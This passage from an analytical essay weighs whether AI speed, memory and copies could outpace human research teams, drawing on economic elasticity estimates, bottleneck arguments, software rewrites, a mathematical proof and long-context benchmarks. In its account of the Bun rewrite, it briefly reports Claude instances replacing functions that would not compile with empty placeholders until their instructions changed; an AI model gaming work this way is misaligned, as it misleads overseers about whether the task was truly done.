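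Forethought doubts that these estimates carry over to AI research. They often come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied by only about a factor of two, whereas automated research could change it by several orders of magnitude. Most also cover short periods, and studies of longer periods find higher elasticities, possibly because firms gradually reorganise their work around whichever input is plentiful. Fast AI researchers might do this in days or weeks.

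A more specific reply is that researchers need experiments rather than computing power itself. If algorithms become twice as efficient, a company can run twice as many experiments on the same chips. A sceptic can answer that the experiments have to be nearly as large as the biggest training runs, so their number doesn't rise. But training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the number of such experiments the world can run has fallen over the past decade. Yet Forethought points out that progress in algorithms didn't slow. This is good evidence that progress doesn't strictly require huge experiments. It is weaker evidence that huge experiments don't matter at all, since companies also hired many more researchers, who may have made up for some of the shortage.

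Forethought also replies that the economic estimates count additional workers but not smarter ones. The median guess among eight AI researchers surveyed was that progress would be six times faster if every employee were as good as the best. This reply doesn't help the disjunctive argument, because an AI that reasons no better than a capable human wouldn't provide that gain. Such an AI could still provide the gain from thinking faster, which the estimates also leave out.

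Forethought also argues that AI might improve by several routes that avoid expensive experiments, such as extrapolating from small trials or building better software around existing models. Only one has to work. This is a disjunctive argument within the larger one, so it needs the same check of whether at least one route could sustain rapid progress by itself.

Forethought's best guess is an elasticity between 0.83 and 1, which means a ceiling of 32 or higher. It gives a 10–40% chance that effective training compute, which combines hardware with the efficiency of algorithms, could grow 100,000-fold in less than a year without more hardware. Such growth would be much harder to achieve than outperforming a human research team, so someone could reject that possibility and still accept that speed or copying is enough for the easier goal.

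Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure the elasticity inside AI companies. They collected 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for 2014 to 2024. If computing and employees can easily replace each other, a company will buy much more computing per employee when computing becomes cheaper relative to salaries. They estimated an elasticity of 2.58, which implies that additional researchers could largely make up for limited computing power.

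They then assumed that what matters is the number of experiments near the size of the largest models, and this time the estimate was −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments. The results differ because the price of a unit of computing fell relative to wages over the period, while the cost of a near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages.

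The data aren't good enough to show which of the two estimates is right. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing, so they assumed it was always one third of training computing at every company. A different but constant ratio would not affect the estimates, but if the ratio changed a lot, both could be wrong, the second badly so. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, call the findings inconclusive and suggest ways to get better evidence. AI companies could give teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power or, more cheaply, ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

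AI systems that do research also use computing power, so adding more of them can leave less for experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite OpenAI's report in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. OpenAI evidently finds this use worthwhile, but the growth rate doesn't show how large the share has become or how many experiments it has displaced. Some models leave this problem out. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), for example, covers only how AI replaces human thinking, and notes that a shortage of computing for experiments could still hold back progress.

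Time can be a bottleneck even if computing power isn't. In Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), each round of AI improvement takes time. Changing the software around a model may take seconds, improving the main training run takes months, and developing a new way to make chips can take decades. If these times can't shrink towards zero, AI can't improve without limit in a finite period. But even a tenfold speed-up would produce a decade of human-paced progress every year. The disjunctive argument needs only a large finite gain, so it can still hold if unlimited improvement is impossible.

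### Weak links in the wider economy

The Stanford economist Charles Jones makes a similar case about the whole economy. He argues that production depends on "weak links", tasks that hold back total output however well everything else goes. Jones (2026) writes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that computers can invert matrices very quickly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test.

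Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, model this with an elasticity of substitution between tasks below 1, so that even infinite output of some tasks leaves total output finite. They estimate that if American businesses had automated no further tasks after 1950, while their existing machines and workers kept improving at the historical rate, 87% of productivity growth up to 2023 would have disappeared. This implies that most of the gain came from using machines for more tasks, rather than from better machines on the same tasks. The estimate relies on ChatGPT's judgement of which tasks were automated when, so the exact figure deserves some caution. But if it is roughly right, an enormous advantage on a fixed set of tasks may be worth surprisingly little.

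In one set of projections, annual growth reaches only 2.5% by 2075 if AI continues the historical pattern of automation. If the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, growth explodes around 2060, but only once machines have taken over the last weak links.

Others expect this to happen much sooner. In *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor expects earlier automation and so predicts annual growth of at least 30% by 2040, compared with 13% in Jones's fastest scenario. Economists also disagree among themselves. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) contrasts Jones's work with a model by Davidson and colleagues, in which explosive growth is possible despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough. In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026), Coey largely attributes the gap between economists' and AI researchers' forecasts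 to how seriously economists take weak links.

How a weak link affects the disjunctive argument depends on what kind of task it is. Choosing a hypothesis is cognitive work, and the parity premise assumes that the AI can do this as well as a capable human. If it can't, the parity premise is false, and the size of the AI's other advantages hardly matters. If it can, the remaining weak links are physical processes, access to equipment, and decisions that people reserve for humans. Jones's matrix example is therefore an objection to the parity premise, and the soaking steel example is an objection to the claim that one large advantage is enough.

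### Headroom

An advantage can also be worthless because the task has no headroom, which is the gap between good human performance and the best performance possible. A careful ten-year-old never loses at noughts and crosses, so an opponent that thinks a million times faster can do no better than draw.

Katja Grace raised this objection in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022). She argued that it is unclear how much headroom there is above human ability on any given task, and that AI agents might not be radically better than people equipped with machines that aren't agents. The second point implies that an advantage over an unaided person may disappear once the person has good tools.

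Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the objection more specific in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly teams with simple automated tools, either at forecasting events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

A small calculation shows why forecasting might have little headroom. Suppose a candidate has a 60% chance of winning, given everything anyone could find out beforehand, and a good forecaster says 55%. Under a common scoring rule that squares the error, her expected penalty is 0.2425. A perfect forecaster, who says 60%, has an expected penalty of 0.24, which is about 1% lower. The weak point is the assumption that the 60% reflects everything anyone could find out. If an AI could read a million local news reports and learn that the real chance was 90%, the headroom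 would be much larger.

The best work of human mathematicians was clearly far from the limit of what is possible. They had failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis for 167 years before the AI-assisted proof that Williams reported in November 2026. That result can't be credited to speed or memory alone, but it does rule out a general claim that human experts are already close to the best possible performance.

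In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Narayanan call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. They see a "growing chasm" between its performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones, and they argue that the speed of its effects will depend more on human and organisational change than on capability. This version of the sceptical case relies more on bottlenecks than on a lack of room for improvement, and a breakthrough in mathematics doesn't answer it.

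Theoretical limits are a poor guide to how much room for improvement remains. Genewein and colleagues point out that even a superintelligence couldn't play provably perfect chess, because there are too many possible games to search. But chess programs can be very strong without perfect play, since good approximations take far less computing power. In other cases, a limit does leave little room for improvement. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of low-level code that uses a chip at 50% of its capacity, which even the best programmer could make at most twice as efficient.

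Headroom also depends on the measure. A translated contract can't be much better than correct and clear, so there is almost no headroom on quality, but there is plenty on time, since a machine might produce it in a minute instead of a day. A system that improves from one error in 100 answers to one in 10,000 raises its accuracy by only 0.99 percentage points, but makes 100 times fewer errors. Forethought makes a similar point with the average time between failures, which can rise without limit while reliability approaches 100%. The difference matters a great deal for controlling aircraft but hardly at all for recommending films. An advantage counts as sufficient only if there is headroom on the measure that the bar uses.

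### What happens when one step gets faster

Speeding up one step often makes work pile up at the next. Codreanu and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. On average, they said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 25% said it had shrunk. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that as some stages of research get easier, the bottleneck moves to later ones, such as testing and checking.

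A longer backlog can help, because a scientist with fifty hypotheses can test the best five. But the laboratory still tests only five, so the benefit depends on choosing well. The survey also relies on the scientists' own estimates, so it is better evidence of where they feel held up than of how much more they discover.

Anthropic's figures on its own staff show a similar gap between the speed-up in one step and the speed-up in the whole job. Cunningham and colleagues report that lines of code added per engineer per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. Staff estimated that AI had made them about four times as productive, which Cunningham and colleagues consider very likely too high. Amdahl's law supports their view, since an eightfold speed-up in coding would make engineers four times as productive overall only if coding had taken up about 86% of their working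 time. Lines of code are also a poor measure of progress, since AI may write more of them for the same result.

By the third quarter of 2026, daily code per engineer at Anthropic was more than 45 times the 2024 level, according to Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026), a report on the company's securities filing. Yet in a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude had led only 26% of its AI research and development work in August, under human supervision. Writing code and leading research are different, so the two figures can't be combined into one measure of productivity, but they are consistent with writing code no longer being the company's main constraint. The remaining constraint isn't fixed either, since Claude led under 1% of the work in February. Anthropic based this estimate on ratings by its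 own models, so the rise is more informative than the exact level.

Cunningham and colleagues use the fourfold estimate to check whether AI progress has become self-sustaining, meaning that it would accelerate without more people or computing power. They measure progress with an index of AI capabilities on which Claude Opus 4.8 is 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from February 2025. A fourfold increase in productivity over 16 points is about 9% per point. This is below their rough threshold of 15% for self-sustaining acceleration, but they expect it to rise. The disjunctive argument doesn't require AI to reach this threshold, because AI can outperform a human team without making its own progress accelerate.

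Removing a bottleneck also becomes more valuable as everything around it speeds up. In the original corrosion project, a test method that halved the soaking time would have shortened the year-long project by 20%. With an AI that thinks 100 times faster, soaking takes up 99% of the project, and the same method would shorten it by 49%, so the laboratory would have a much stronger reason to look for one. A forecast based on today's methods is therefore likely to be too pessimistic when people are free to change them, although a faster test may not exist.

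### The sceptic's mirror argument

A sceptic can turn the disjunctive argument around and claim that one hard bottleneck is enough to stop AI from getting ahead, even if it has a large advantage. Research has many steps, and a single step that nobody can speed up may hold back the whole process.

Genewein and colleagues list seven possible bottlenecks between human-level AI and superintelligence, with factors that might counter each. They leave open whether any of the bottlenecks would stop progress for years or only slow it. They are writing about progress towards better AI, so several of their bottlenecks have a different effect on an AI that has reached parity and never improves.

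| Possible bottleneck | What might counter it | What it would block in the disjunctive argument |
|---|---|---|
| Too little good training data | Simulations and data that AI generates | Better models, but not faster or more numerous copies of existing ones |
| Too little money, energy or hardware | Income from AI and greater efficiency | Mainly copying, and any other source that needs much more hardware |
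| Neural networks can't reach human level | New methods | The parity premise, and so every source |
| Research gets harder | More capable and more efficient AI researchers | Human rivals as well as AI |
| AI can't form new concepts | Large groups of AIs, or learning by interaction | Parity on work that needs new concepts |
| Nobody can evaluate superhuman AI well enough | AI help with evaluation | Better models, and any gain that depends on slow human checking |
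| Governments or companies deliberately slow AI down | Commercial and international competition | Any source that the restrictions cover |

The data shortage is the clearest example of a bottleneck that could be real without defeating the argument. Forethought replies that software progress largely means getting the same abilities from less computing power and data. Even if that reply is wrong and no company ever trains a better model, existing systems can still run on faster chips.

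Research is getting harder for both humans and AI. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that keeping computer chips improving at their historical rate takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s. Training that many people takes years, but a company might run 20 times as many AI researchers within hours by taking computers off other work, or within weeks by installing new ones. If anything, the growing difficulty favours AI in the cognitive part of research, because its workforce can expand faster.

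The mirror argument succeeds when the same bottleneck affects every source and keeps each one below the bar. In the corrosion project, the 146 days of soaking are such a bottleneck if the bar is finishing in a tenth of the time. Faster thinking, more copies and better teamwork can't shorten them, and a larger memory could help only if it held data that made the test unnecessary. As long as the test is necessary and its length is fixed, the sceptic needs no other objection. If the bar is finishing sooner than a single expert, the 146 days don't block the conclusion, because the expert has to wait just as long.

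A bottleneck that affects only one source of advantage, such as a shortage of chips for running copies, weakens the argument much less, because the sceptic still has to answer the other three.

It is also easy to overestimate the risk from bottlenecks in the mirror argument. If each of the seven had an independent 20% chance of appearing, the chance of at least one would be 79%. But a bottleneck that appears may only slow the work or block a single source. If only two of the seven would keep every source below the bar, the figure falls to 36%. Some of the seven may also have been counted already. The possible failure of neural networks and the possible inability to form new concepts are both reasons to doubt parity, so a sceptic who has lowered the probability of parity because of them can't count them again as bottlenecks.

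## How much speed alone is worth

The case for speed usually starts with Bostrom's hardware figures. A neuron fires at most about 200 times a second, while a processor runs about two billion cycles a second, which is ten million times as many. A mind that much faster than ours would do a year of thinking in about three seconds. No AI comes close to this, because a thought takes many firings in a brain and far more cycles in a machine.

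In the passage that AI Impacts reproduces, Bostrom pointed out that anything the brain does in under a second can involve at most about a hundred operations in sequence. The brain copes with this limit by using billions of neurons at once. A language model also does many calculations at once, but it has to finish each token, a short piece of text averaging about three-quarters of an English word, before it can start the next. Each token takes calculations with billions of numbers.

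### From clock cycles to words

Reading and writing speeds give a more useful comparison. Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, gives enough detail about one large project to estimate them. Over 11 days, up to 64 instances of Anthropic's model Claude read 5.9 billion tokens of new text and wrote 690 million. If all 64 ran throughout, each wrote roughly 510 words a minute (about 11 tokens a second) and read about 4,400. A typical adult types about 40 words a minute and reads about 240, so each instance wrote about 13 times as fast as a person types and read about 18 times as fast.

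The clock speeds fit these figures once we count cycles per word. At 510 words a minute, a two-gigahertz processor uses about 235 million cycles per word. A neuron can fire at most 300 times in the time a typist takes to write a word. The processor's clock is ten million times as fast as the neuron, but it uses nearly 800,000 times as many cycles per word, so it produces words about 13 times as fast as the typist.

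These estimates are rough. They include time that the instances spent waiting for other software, and 64 was the peak number of instances, so a working instance was probably faster than the average. Code also splits into tokens differently from English prose.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, expects a somewhat larger advantage. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he describes a future "powerful AI" that absorbs information and acts at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, though he says the response time of the physical world or of the software it works with may limit it. Elsewhere in the essay, he writes that AI systems can operate hundreds of times faster than people, but then supposes only ten AI actions for every human one. The figures from Sumner's project are near the bottom of the 10-to-100 range. Amodei's powerful AI is also smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields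 and runs as millions of copies, so only his speed estimate is relevant here.

Comparing how long a model and a person take to finish a whole task equally well is a better test of speed than counting words per minute. A model can write quickly but have to redo most of its work, or write thousands of words to solve a problem that an expert solves almost immediately.

### Two software rewrites

Sumner, who works at Anthropic, used Claude to rewrite Bun, a tool for running and building JavaScript programs. He moved its 535,496 lines of code from the programming language Zig to Rust, which rules out many common memory errors. He estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year. The rewrite took 11 days, which is about 33 times as fast in calendar time.

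Most of that gain came from the number of instances. Three engineers working for a year supply 1,095 engineer-days, while 64 instances working for 11 days supply 704 instance-days, so each instance did only about 1.6 times as much per calendar day as an engineer would. The instances also worked around the clock, 168 hours a week instead of 40. Per hour of work, each one achieved a little over a third of what Sumner would expect from an engineer, even though it wrote 13 times as fast as a person types.

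This may understate their speed. For each instance that wrote code, two others looked for mistakes and another applied the corrections, which is more checking than most human teams do. The project log also shows hundreds of saved changes in some hours and only one or two in others, so the average number of instances at work may have been well below 64. If it was 16, each instance did about six times as much as an engineer would in the same calendar time. Even then, a single instance would have needed about six months to do the project.

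A single instance that worked 64 times faster could have matched the whole group by doing each instance's job in turn. It would also have avoided some of the group's problems, such as instances interfering with each other's unsaved work. A group of 64 can't always match one instance that is 64 times faster, because it can't divide up a task in which every step depends on the one before. A given multiple of speed is therefore worth at least as much as the same multiple of copies, as long as one instance can keep track of all the work. But AI companies can add copies much more easily than they can make a single instance 64 times faster.

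Writing the code faster would have saved little time. According to the log, the instances added about 750,000 lines between 7 a.m. and 4 p.m. on the first full day, but none of the code worked yet. They spent the next ten days fixing about 16,000 errors that stopped it from compiling, and then getting it to pass Bun's tests on six types of computer. Some tests took more than a minute each, and a single slow search could freeze the machine's disk for minutes. A model that thought ten times faster would have waited just as long for the disk, which illustrates Amodei's caveat about software.

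The project also needed a person. Sumner spent about three hours working out with Claude how to translate Zig into Rust, and then monitored the work for most of the 11 days. At one point, Claude instances began replacing functions that wouldn't compile with empty placeholders. He changed their instructions, and a few hours later they stopped. The work would have cost around $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices, and it introduced 19 known faults, all of which the team has since fixed.

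GitHub carried out a rewrite of similar size at a very different pace when it rewrote the program that runs its Copilot coding agent in more than 800,000 lines of Rust. According to Jovanović (2026), in *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration*, this took about 14.5 weeks and roughly $120,000 in tokens. AI agents wrote most of the code. The engineer Stephen Toub led the project, while teammates reviewed the work and built the parts that connect it to other software.

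That is about nine times as long as the Bun rewrite. The method probably explains more of the difference than the speed at which AI writes code, which can't explain it, since Claude had drafted most of Bun in a day. InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026) reports that GitHub made the change in 128 separate steps, with human review, and kept releasing new versions throughout. Sumner replaced everything at once. Sumner's estimate for Bun suggests that a small team might have needed a year or two to do GitHub's rewrite by hand. If so, the rewrite was about four to seven times faster with AI in calendar time.

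Both comparisons rely on guesses about projects that nobody would have attempted by hand. Toub (2026), in *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot*, writes that a rewrite of this size "wasn't affordable before agents", and Sumner thinks the realistic alternative was to keep fixing bugs one at a time. An engineer's guess about a year of work that nobody did could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

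In a smaller case, human review was more directly the bottleneck. The programmer Julien Danjou used AI to move a project to Rust, a language he was still learning. He estimates that the AI could have generated the code in a few days, but the project took three weeks to a month because he was reading every change while also running a company. If the AI had written the code instantly, he would have finished only a few days sooner.

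### A proof on the third day

Speed is harder to separate from better reasoning in mathematics than in software, where people can usually estimate how long the work would have taken them. The Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture concerns low-degree polynomials whose inputs are strings of 0s and 1s and whose values stay between 0 and 1. The conjecture is that if such a polynomial's value varies a reasonable amount, then flipping some single bit of the input must change the value noticeably. This matters because it implies that a quantum computer can't answer yes-or-no questions about random data with exponentially fewer queries to the data than an ordinary computer needs.

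*A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) reports that a research system built by the startup Physical Superintelligence (PSI) completed a proof on the third day of a run. The conjecture had been open since 2008. The system used several instances of a non-public Anthropic model, and Lean accepted its proof.

The ratio of eighteen years to three days, about 2,000, doesn't measure the AI's speedup, because mathematicians didn't work on the problem continuously and the AI could draw on everything they had found in the meantime. For example, four researchers at Stanford had settled the conjecture's prediction for a special class of quantum algorithms as recently as August 2026.

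Aaronson (2026), in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, thinks humans would very likely have found a proof with some more years. If he is right, AI found a proof sooner than human reasoning would have. This supports the view that some famous problems stay open for lack of time, and that a faster mind could solve them.

This doesn't show that speed alone produced the proof. At Amodei's upper figure of 100 times human speed, one instance working around the clock for three days would do about three and a half years of a person's work. People had almost certainly spent much longer than that on the conjecture, since Aaronson describes experts and graduate students who built research programmes around it. A talented person who started in 2026 with all the partial results might have needed only a few years, but the system more likely also benefited from running many instances,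 from better reasoning, or from both. PSI doesn't give the number of instances, and Aaronson doesn't know how much the startup's own software contributed, so outsiders can't tell how much each factor mattered.

### A faster mind in a slow world

A mind gains from speed only relative to something that hasn't sped up. In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, Hutter (2012) imagines simulated people in a simulated world. If extra computing power speeds up the people and their surroundings equally, they notice no change and gain nothing from their own point of view, because everything around them still takes just as long by their own clocks. If they could see our world, it would seem to slow down.

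This doesn't refute the argument for machine advantage, because that argument compares AI with people who haven't sped up. An AI that does a year's work in a week is ahead of them even if the week feels like a year to it. Hutter's point matters more for competition between AI systems. If two companies' systems both become 100 times faster, neither company gains an advantage over the other, though both outpace an unaided human team.

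Hutter also considers a mind that speeds up while its surroundings don't. He expects it to make better decisions because it can think longer about each observation, but he suspects there is a limit to what anyone can do with a fixed amount of information. In the corrosion project, the 146 days of soaking would feel like 40 years to an AI that thinks 100 times faster than the researcher. It could plan the analysis thoroughly and prepare for every likely result. But for most of those 40 years it would learn nothing about whether this coating works, because the steel wouldn't have corroded yet.

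In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers distinguishes an intelligence explosion from a speed explosion, in which machines design faster processors and then run on them. His example starts with processors that double in speed every two years. Once AI with human-level ability does the design work, the first doubling takes two years, the next takes one because the designers now work twice as fast, and the one after that takes six months. The total never exceeds four years (2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + …), so speed would become infinite if the laws of physics allowed it.

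Chalmers holds that a speed explosion and an intelligence explosion could each happen without the other. He stipulates that a gain in speed alone doesn't count as a gain in intelligence. If each generation is twice as fast and 10% more intelligent, speed and intelligence both grow without limit within the same four years. An estimate of what speed alone is worth has to exclude the 10% gain in intelligence.

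Sotala noted that a speed explosion could continue only until it met some bottleneck, such as building the computers. Suppose processor speed doubles every two years, with one year spent designing each new processor and one year making it. Faster designers would shorten only the design year, so ten doublings, a thousandfold increase in speed, would take about 12 years instead of 20. Speed would not explode, because each doubling would still take more than a year.

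### Answers that more time doesn't reach

If speed isn't the same as intelligence, a faster mind may still never reach some answers. Hutter remarks that humans are "not faster but more intelligent than dogs", and a dog that thought a million times faster would presumably still never learn algebra. He also notes that some algorithms stop improving however much computing power they get, especially on complex learning problems. Others, called anytime algorithms, give better answers the longer they run. A sceptic about speed could argue that, on the problems that matter most, human-level AI might also stop improving with more computing power.

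Even where more time helps, it may help very little. Suppose each step of a proof offers ten plausible ways to continue and the AI can't tell which are promising. It then has to search ten times as many possibilities to look one step further ahead. A 100-fold gain in speed therefore lets it look only two steps further in the same time, whereas a better sense of which steps are promising could let it skip most of the search.

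The reply is that people don't search blindly, and under the parity premise the AI has a capable human's sense of what to try. Suppose a good mathematician has a 1% chance of solving a problem in any given month. An AI with the same ability but 100 times the speed does 100 months of work in one. If the monthly chances are independent, its chance of success in that month is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. If the problem needs an idea that this mathematician would never have, the chance is zero however many months the AI works. If the two kinds of problem seem equally likely, the overall chance of success in one month is about 32%.

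The calculation assumes that the AI can recognise a correct answer when it finds one. Lean can check proofs. For Bun, a set of tests served a similar purpose, making about a million separate checks and written in a different language from the program. The tests missed 19 faults, most of which came from code that looked the same in Zig and Rust but behaved differently. Where no such check exists, as in choosing a company's strategy, the AI can generate 100 options but has little to help it pick the best.

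A fast AI can often produce results faster than people can understand them, though automatic checking can keep up. In October 2026 OpenAI released 372 mathematical results at once, some of them with Lean certificates. The next day, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* that humans had apparently understood almost none of the proofs so far. This hardly matters if the bar is to establish that theorems are true, but if the bar is to advance human understanding of mathematics, people's reading speed limits progress.

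The sceptic's objection also applies to the human team. If no amount of ordinary human thinking would reach an answer, a team of ordinary humans won't reach it either, so the AI is no worse than the team on that problem. The objection is strongest when the team includes people with better ideas than the AI. A group of 20,000 experts probably has several members who are much more original than a capable specialist, and speed wouldn't make the AI as original as they are.

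### Where speed could be enough

We can estimate how fast an AI with no other advantage would need to be to clear each bar on work that consists entirely of thinking. The estimates below assume a single instance that works around the clock, which gives it 4.2 times the hours of someone who works 40 hours a week. They also assume that the human team loses no time to meetings or misunderstandings, which favours the humans.

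| Bar | Thinking speed needed, relative to one person |
|---|---|
| Keep up with a single expert | About a quarter |
| Ten times the output of a ten-person team | 24 times |
| Match a firm of 5,000 people | About 1,200 times |
| Do in one year what 20,000 experts do in ten | About 48,000 times |

Amodei's range of 10 to 100 times meets the first two thresholds but falls well short of the others. Speed alone could therefore be enough against an expert or a small team, but not against the collective that Genewein and colleagues describe, unless AI becomes hundreds of times faster than Amodei expects. Running one instance faster may also use chips that could have run more copies.

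The Bun figures give reason to doubt that speed alone clears the second bar. If an instance gets through less work in an hour than an engineer does, its speed at producing text is worth much less than a factor of 13. The case for speed is stronger for self-contained calculations like those in *TheoPhysEval*. A mind at parity that did such work 24 times faster would clear the second bar on speed alone.

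Speed alone is most likely to be enough on long chains of reasoning in which each step depends on the last, because extra workers can't shorten them. It can also be decisive when an answer quickly loses value over time, and Sotala thought the advantage would be especially noticeable in decisions of this kind. If an intruder needs an hour to copy a company's files, a defender who works out a response in five minutes may save nearly all of them, while an equally good defender who takes two hours saves none.

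Speed gives little advantage when most of the work is waiting, whether for steel to corrode or for a reviewer to read code. Amdahl's law limits the gain however fast the AI thinks. Speed also gives little advantage when the AI lacks information, as in predicting an election that depends on something nobody has yet found out. Much work with other people has both problems. An AI negotiator might prepare its next offer in a second, but the other side may still take a week to consult its lawyers, and more thought in the meantime won't reveal what the lawyers will advise.

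## How much memory alone is worth

A fast mind can still lack a fact published years ago. An AI with a large enough memory might already know it, along with millions of others, more than any one person has read. To isolate the value of memory, suppose the AI works at a person's pace, runs as a single instance and reasons no better than a capable human.

A language model's "memory" can mean the knowledge it acquires in training, the text it can process at once, or the records it keeps of its own work. Current models' knowledge covers far more subjects than any person's, but their ability to learn from their own work is much less impressive.

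### What the sizes mean

Training stores knowledge in a model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine what text it produces. The closest human counterpart is long-term memory. In the passage that AI Impacts reproduces, Bostrom cites an estimate that an adult brain stores about a billion bits. That equals 125 megabytes, or roughly 20 million words of plain text. The model Qwen3.5-397B has 397 billion weights, which occupy about 6.4 trillion bits at 16 bits each.

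The ratio of 6,400 to 1 compares the model's storage capacity with an estimate of how much a brain has stored, so it doesn't mean that the model knows 6,400 times as much. The brain's capacity may exceed that estimate, because Bostrom thought it unclear whether people live long enough to fill their memories. The model's weights also have to hold its grammar, programming ability and everything else it can do, so only part of them is available for facts.

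The context window is the text a model can take into account at one time, including its instructions, any documents and the conversation so far. It grew from 2,048 tokens in GPT-3 to a million in DeepSeek-V4 (Tran and Saparov, 2026, *GraphNIAH*). A million tokens is about 750,000 words, which would take a typical adult about 52 hours to read. Willison (2026) reported in March that Anthropic had made windows of this size generally available for two of its models at the standard price.

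Bostrom warned against comparing the four or five chunks in human working memory directly with a computer's RAM. A chunk can be a single digit or, for a chess master, a familiar arrangement of several pieces. A model's context window is also partly like the papers on a person's desk, which she can consult without holding them in mind. Sotala suggested that extra parallel computing power might act like a larger working memory, letting a mind weigh more considerations in a single decision. A large context window does this only if the model can both look up the facts in it and combine them.

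AI agents can also keep lasting records of their work, such as transcripts, notes and written procedures called skills. A model's weights normally stay fixed while it works, so it benefits from these records only when the software around it puts them back into the context window. The human counterpart is what an employee picks up on the job. Capacity matters little here because storage is cheap. The hard parts are recording a useful lesson and finding it again when it applies. (The owner can also copy the records to other instances, but that gain belongs to copying.)

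### Breadth of knowledge

*Continual Learning Exam* (2026) gives some idea of how broad a current model's competence is. Its 120 tasks cover 89 professional roles in fields including finance, healthcare, law and engineering. Each task is a series of five assignments, and the agent must satisfy every item on a checklist to pass an assignment. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 passed the first assignment in 95 of the 120 tasks on its first attempt. A person trained in one or two of those jobs would struggle with most of the rest. But the assignments come with working files and also test reasoning and software use, so the score reflects more than remembered facts.

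The physics problems in *TheoPhysEval* come closer to testing retained knowledge, since GPT-6 Astra did almost as well without web access as with it.

### Using a long text

In the simplest test of a context window, researchers hide one fact in a long, unrelated text and ask the model for it. *HELM Long Context* (Mai and Attia, 2025) points out that earlier long-context models failed even tests like this, and that a model can accept a long text without being able to use it well.

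In a harder version, a long conversation contains eight nearly identical requests, and the model has to reproduce its answer to a particular one. *Long Context Benchmarks* (2026) collects results for three models that all advertised a million-token window. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 76% at a million tokens and Gemini 3 Pro scored 24.5%, while GPT-5.4 scored 36.6% on texts between 512,000 and a million tokens long. A person who had just spent 52 hours reading the same conversation without taking notes would probably do badly too.

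Models usually become less accurate as the text they are given gets longer. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) compared 26 models at two lengths, and all of them answered questions about documents less accurately at 128,000 tokens than at 32,000. GLM 4.5 Air, for example, invented answers 3% of the time with the shorter texts and 12% with the longer ones. In *LOCA-bench* (2026), which tests agents, Claude Opus 4.5 got 96% of tasks right at 8,000 tokens, but average accuracy across models dropped quickly beyond that length. Position matters too, as the three models in *General Decision Models* (2026) made least use of evidence near the middle of a text. Chroma's earlier *Context Rot* found similar unreliability in 18 older models, even on simple tasks. Chroma has a commercial interest in that finding because it sells software for choosing which text to give a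 model, but the other tests agree with it.

The difficulty of the questions matters as well as the length of the text. *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026) kept its artificial texts at 128,000 tokens and made the questions harder. Models such as GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 did well on several of the basic tasks, but their performance collapsed as the difficulty rose.

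Tran and Saparov tested how well models combine facts. They gave each model descriptions of real scientific papers with their references, and asked whether a chain of citations connected one paper to another. The text contained every fact the model needed, but also misleading chains as long as the right one. When the right chain was 16 or 32 papers long, the GPT-5.6 and Qwen3.5 models did no better than guessing, mostly because they kept answering no. Tran and Saparov also asked the models to count the papers that could be reached from a given starting point, and four of the eight models never got this right. More reasoning effort didn't reliably help.

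*Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog* (2026) found a similar limit in logic problems. GPT-5.5 stayed accurate up to a depth of 16 steps and then declined, and Claude Opus 4.7 was close to chance at 22 steps. Yet the texts were well within both models' context windows.

A million-token window is therefore not a vastly larger working memory. These tests may still exaggerate the practical weakness, because an agent can write a short program that follows citations without error. They also leave out the strongest models, since GPT-5.6 is older than GPT-6 Astra, which did so well in physics.

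### Learning from experience

Running the same system with and without its records is the cleanest way to measure how much they help. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze et al., 2026) did this in six areas, including software engineering, disease forecasting and poker. In one task, the agent answers 40 questions about a database of product reviews. The database has obscure labels, and lists prices in cents for electronics and in dollars for everything else. The agent can make up to 15 exploratory queries per question and scores higher if it uses fewer. An agent that remembers what it has worked out should need fewer queries as it goes on, at least until a reorganisation halfway through makes some of its knowledge out of date.

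Asawa and colleagues calculate the share of the possible improvement that memory delivers:

gain = (score with memory − score without) / (maximum score − score without)

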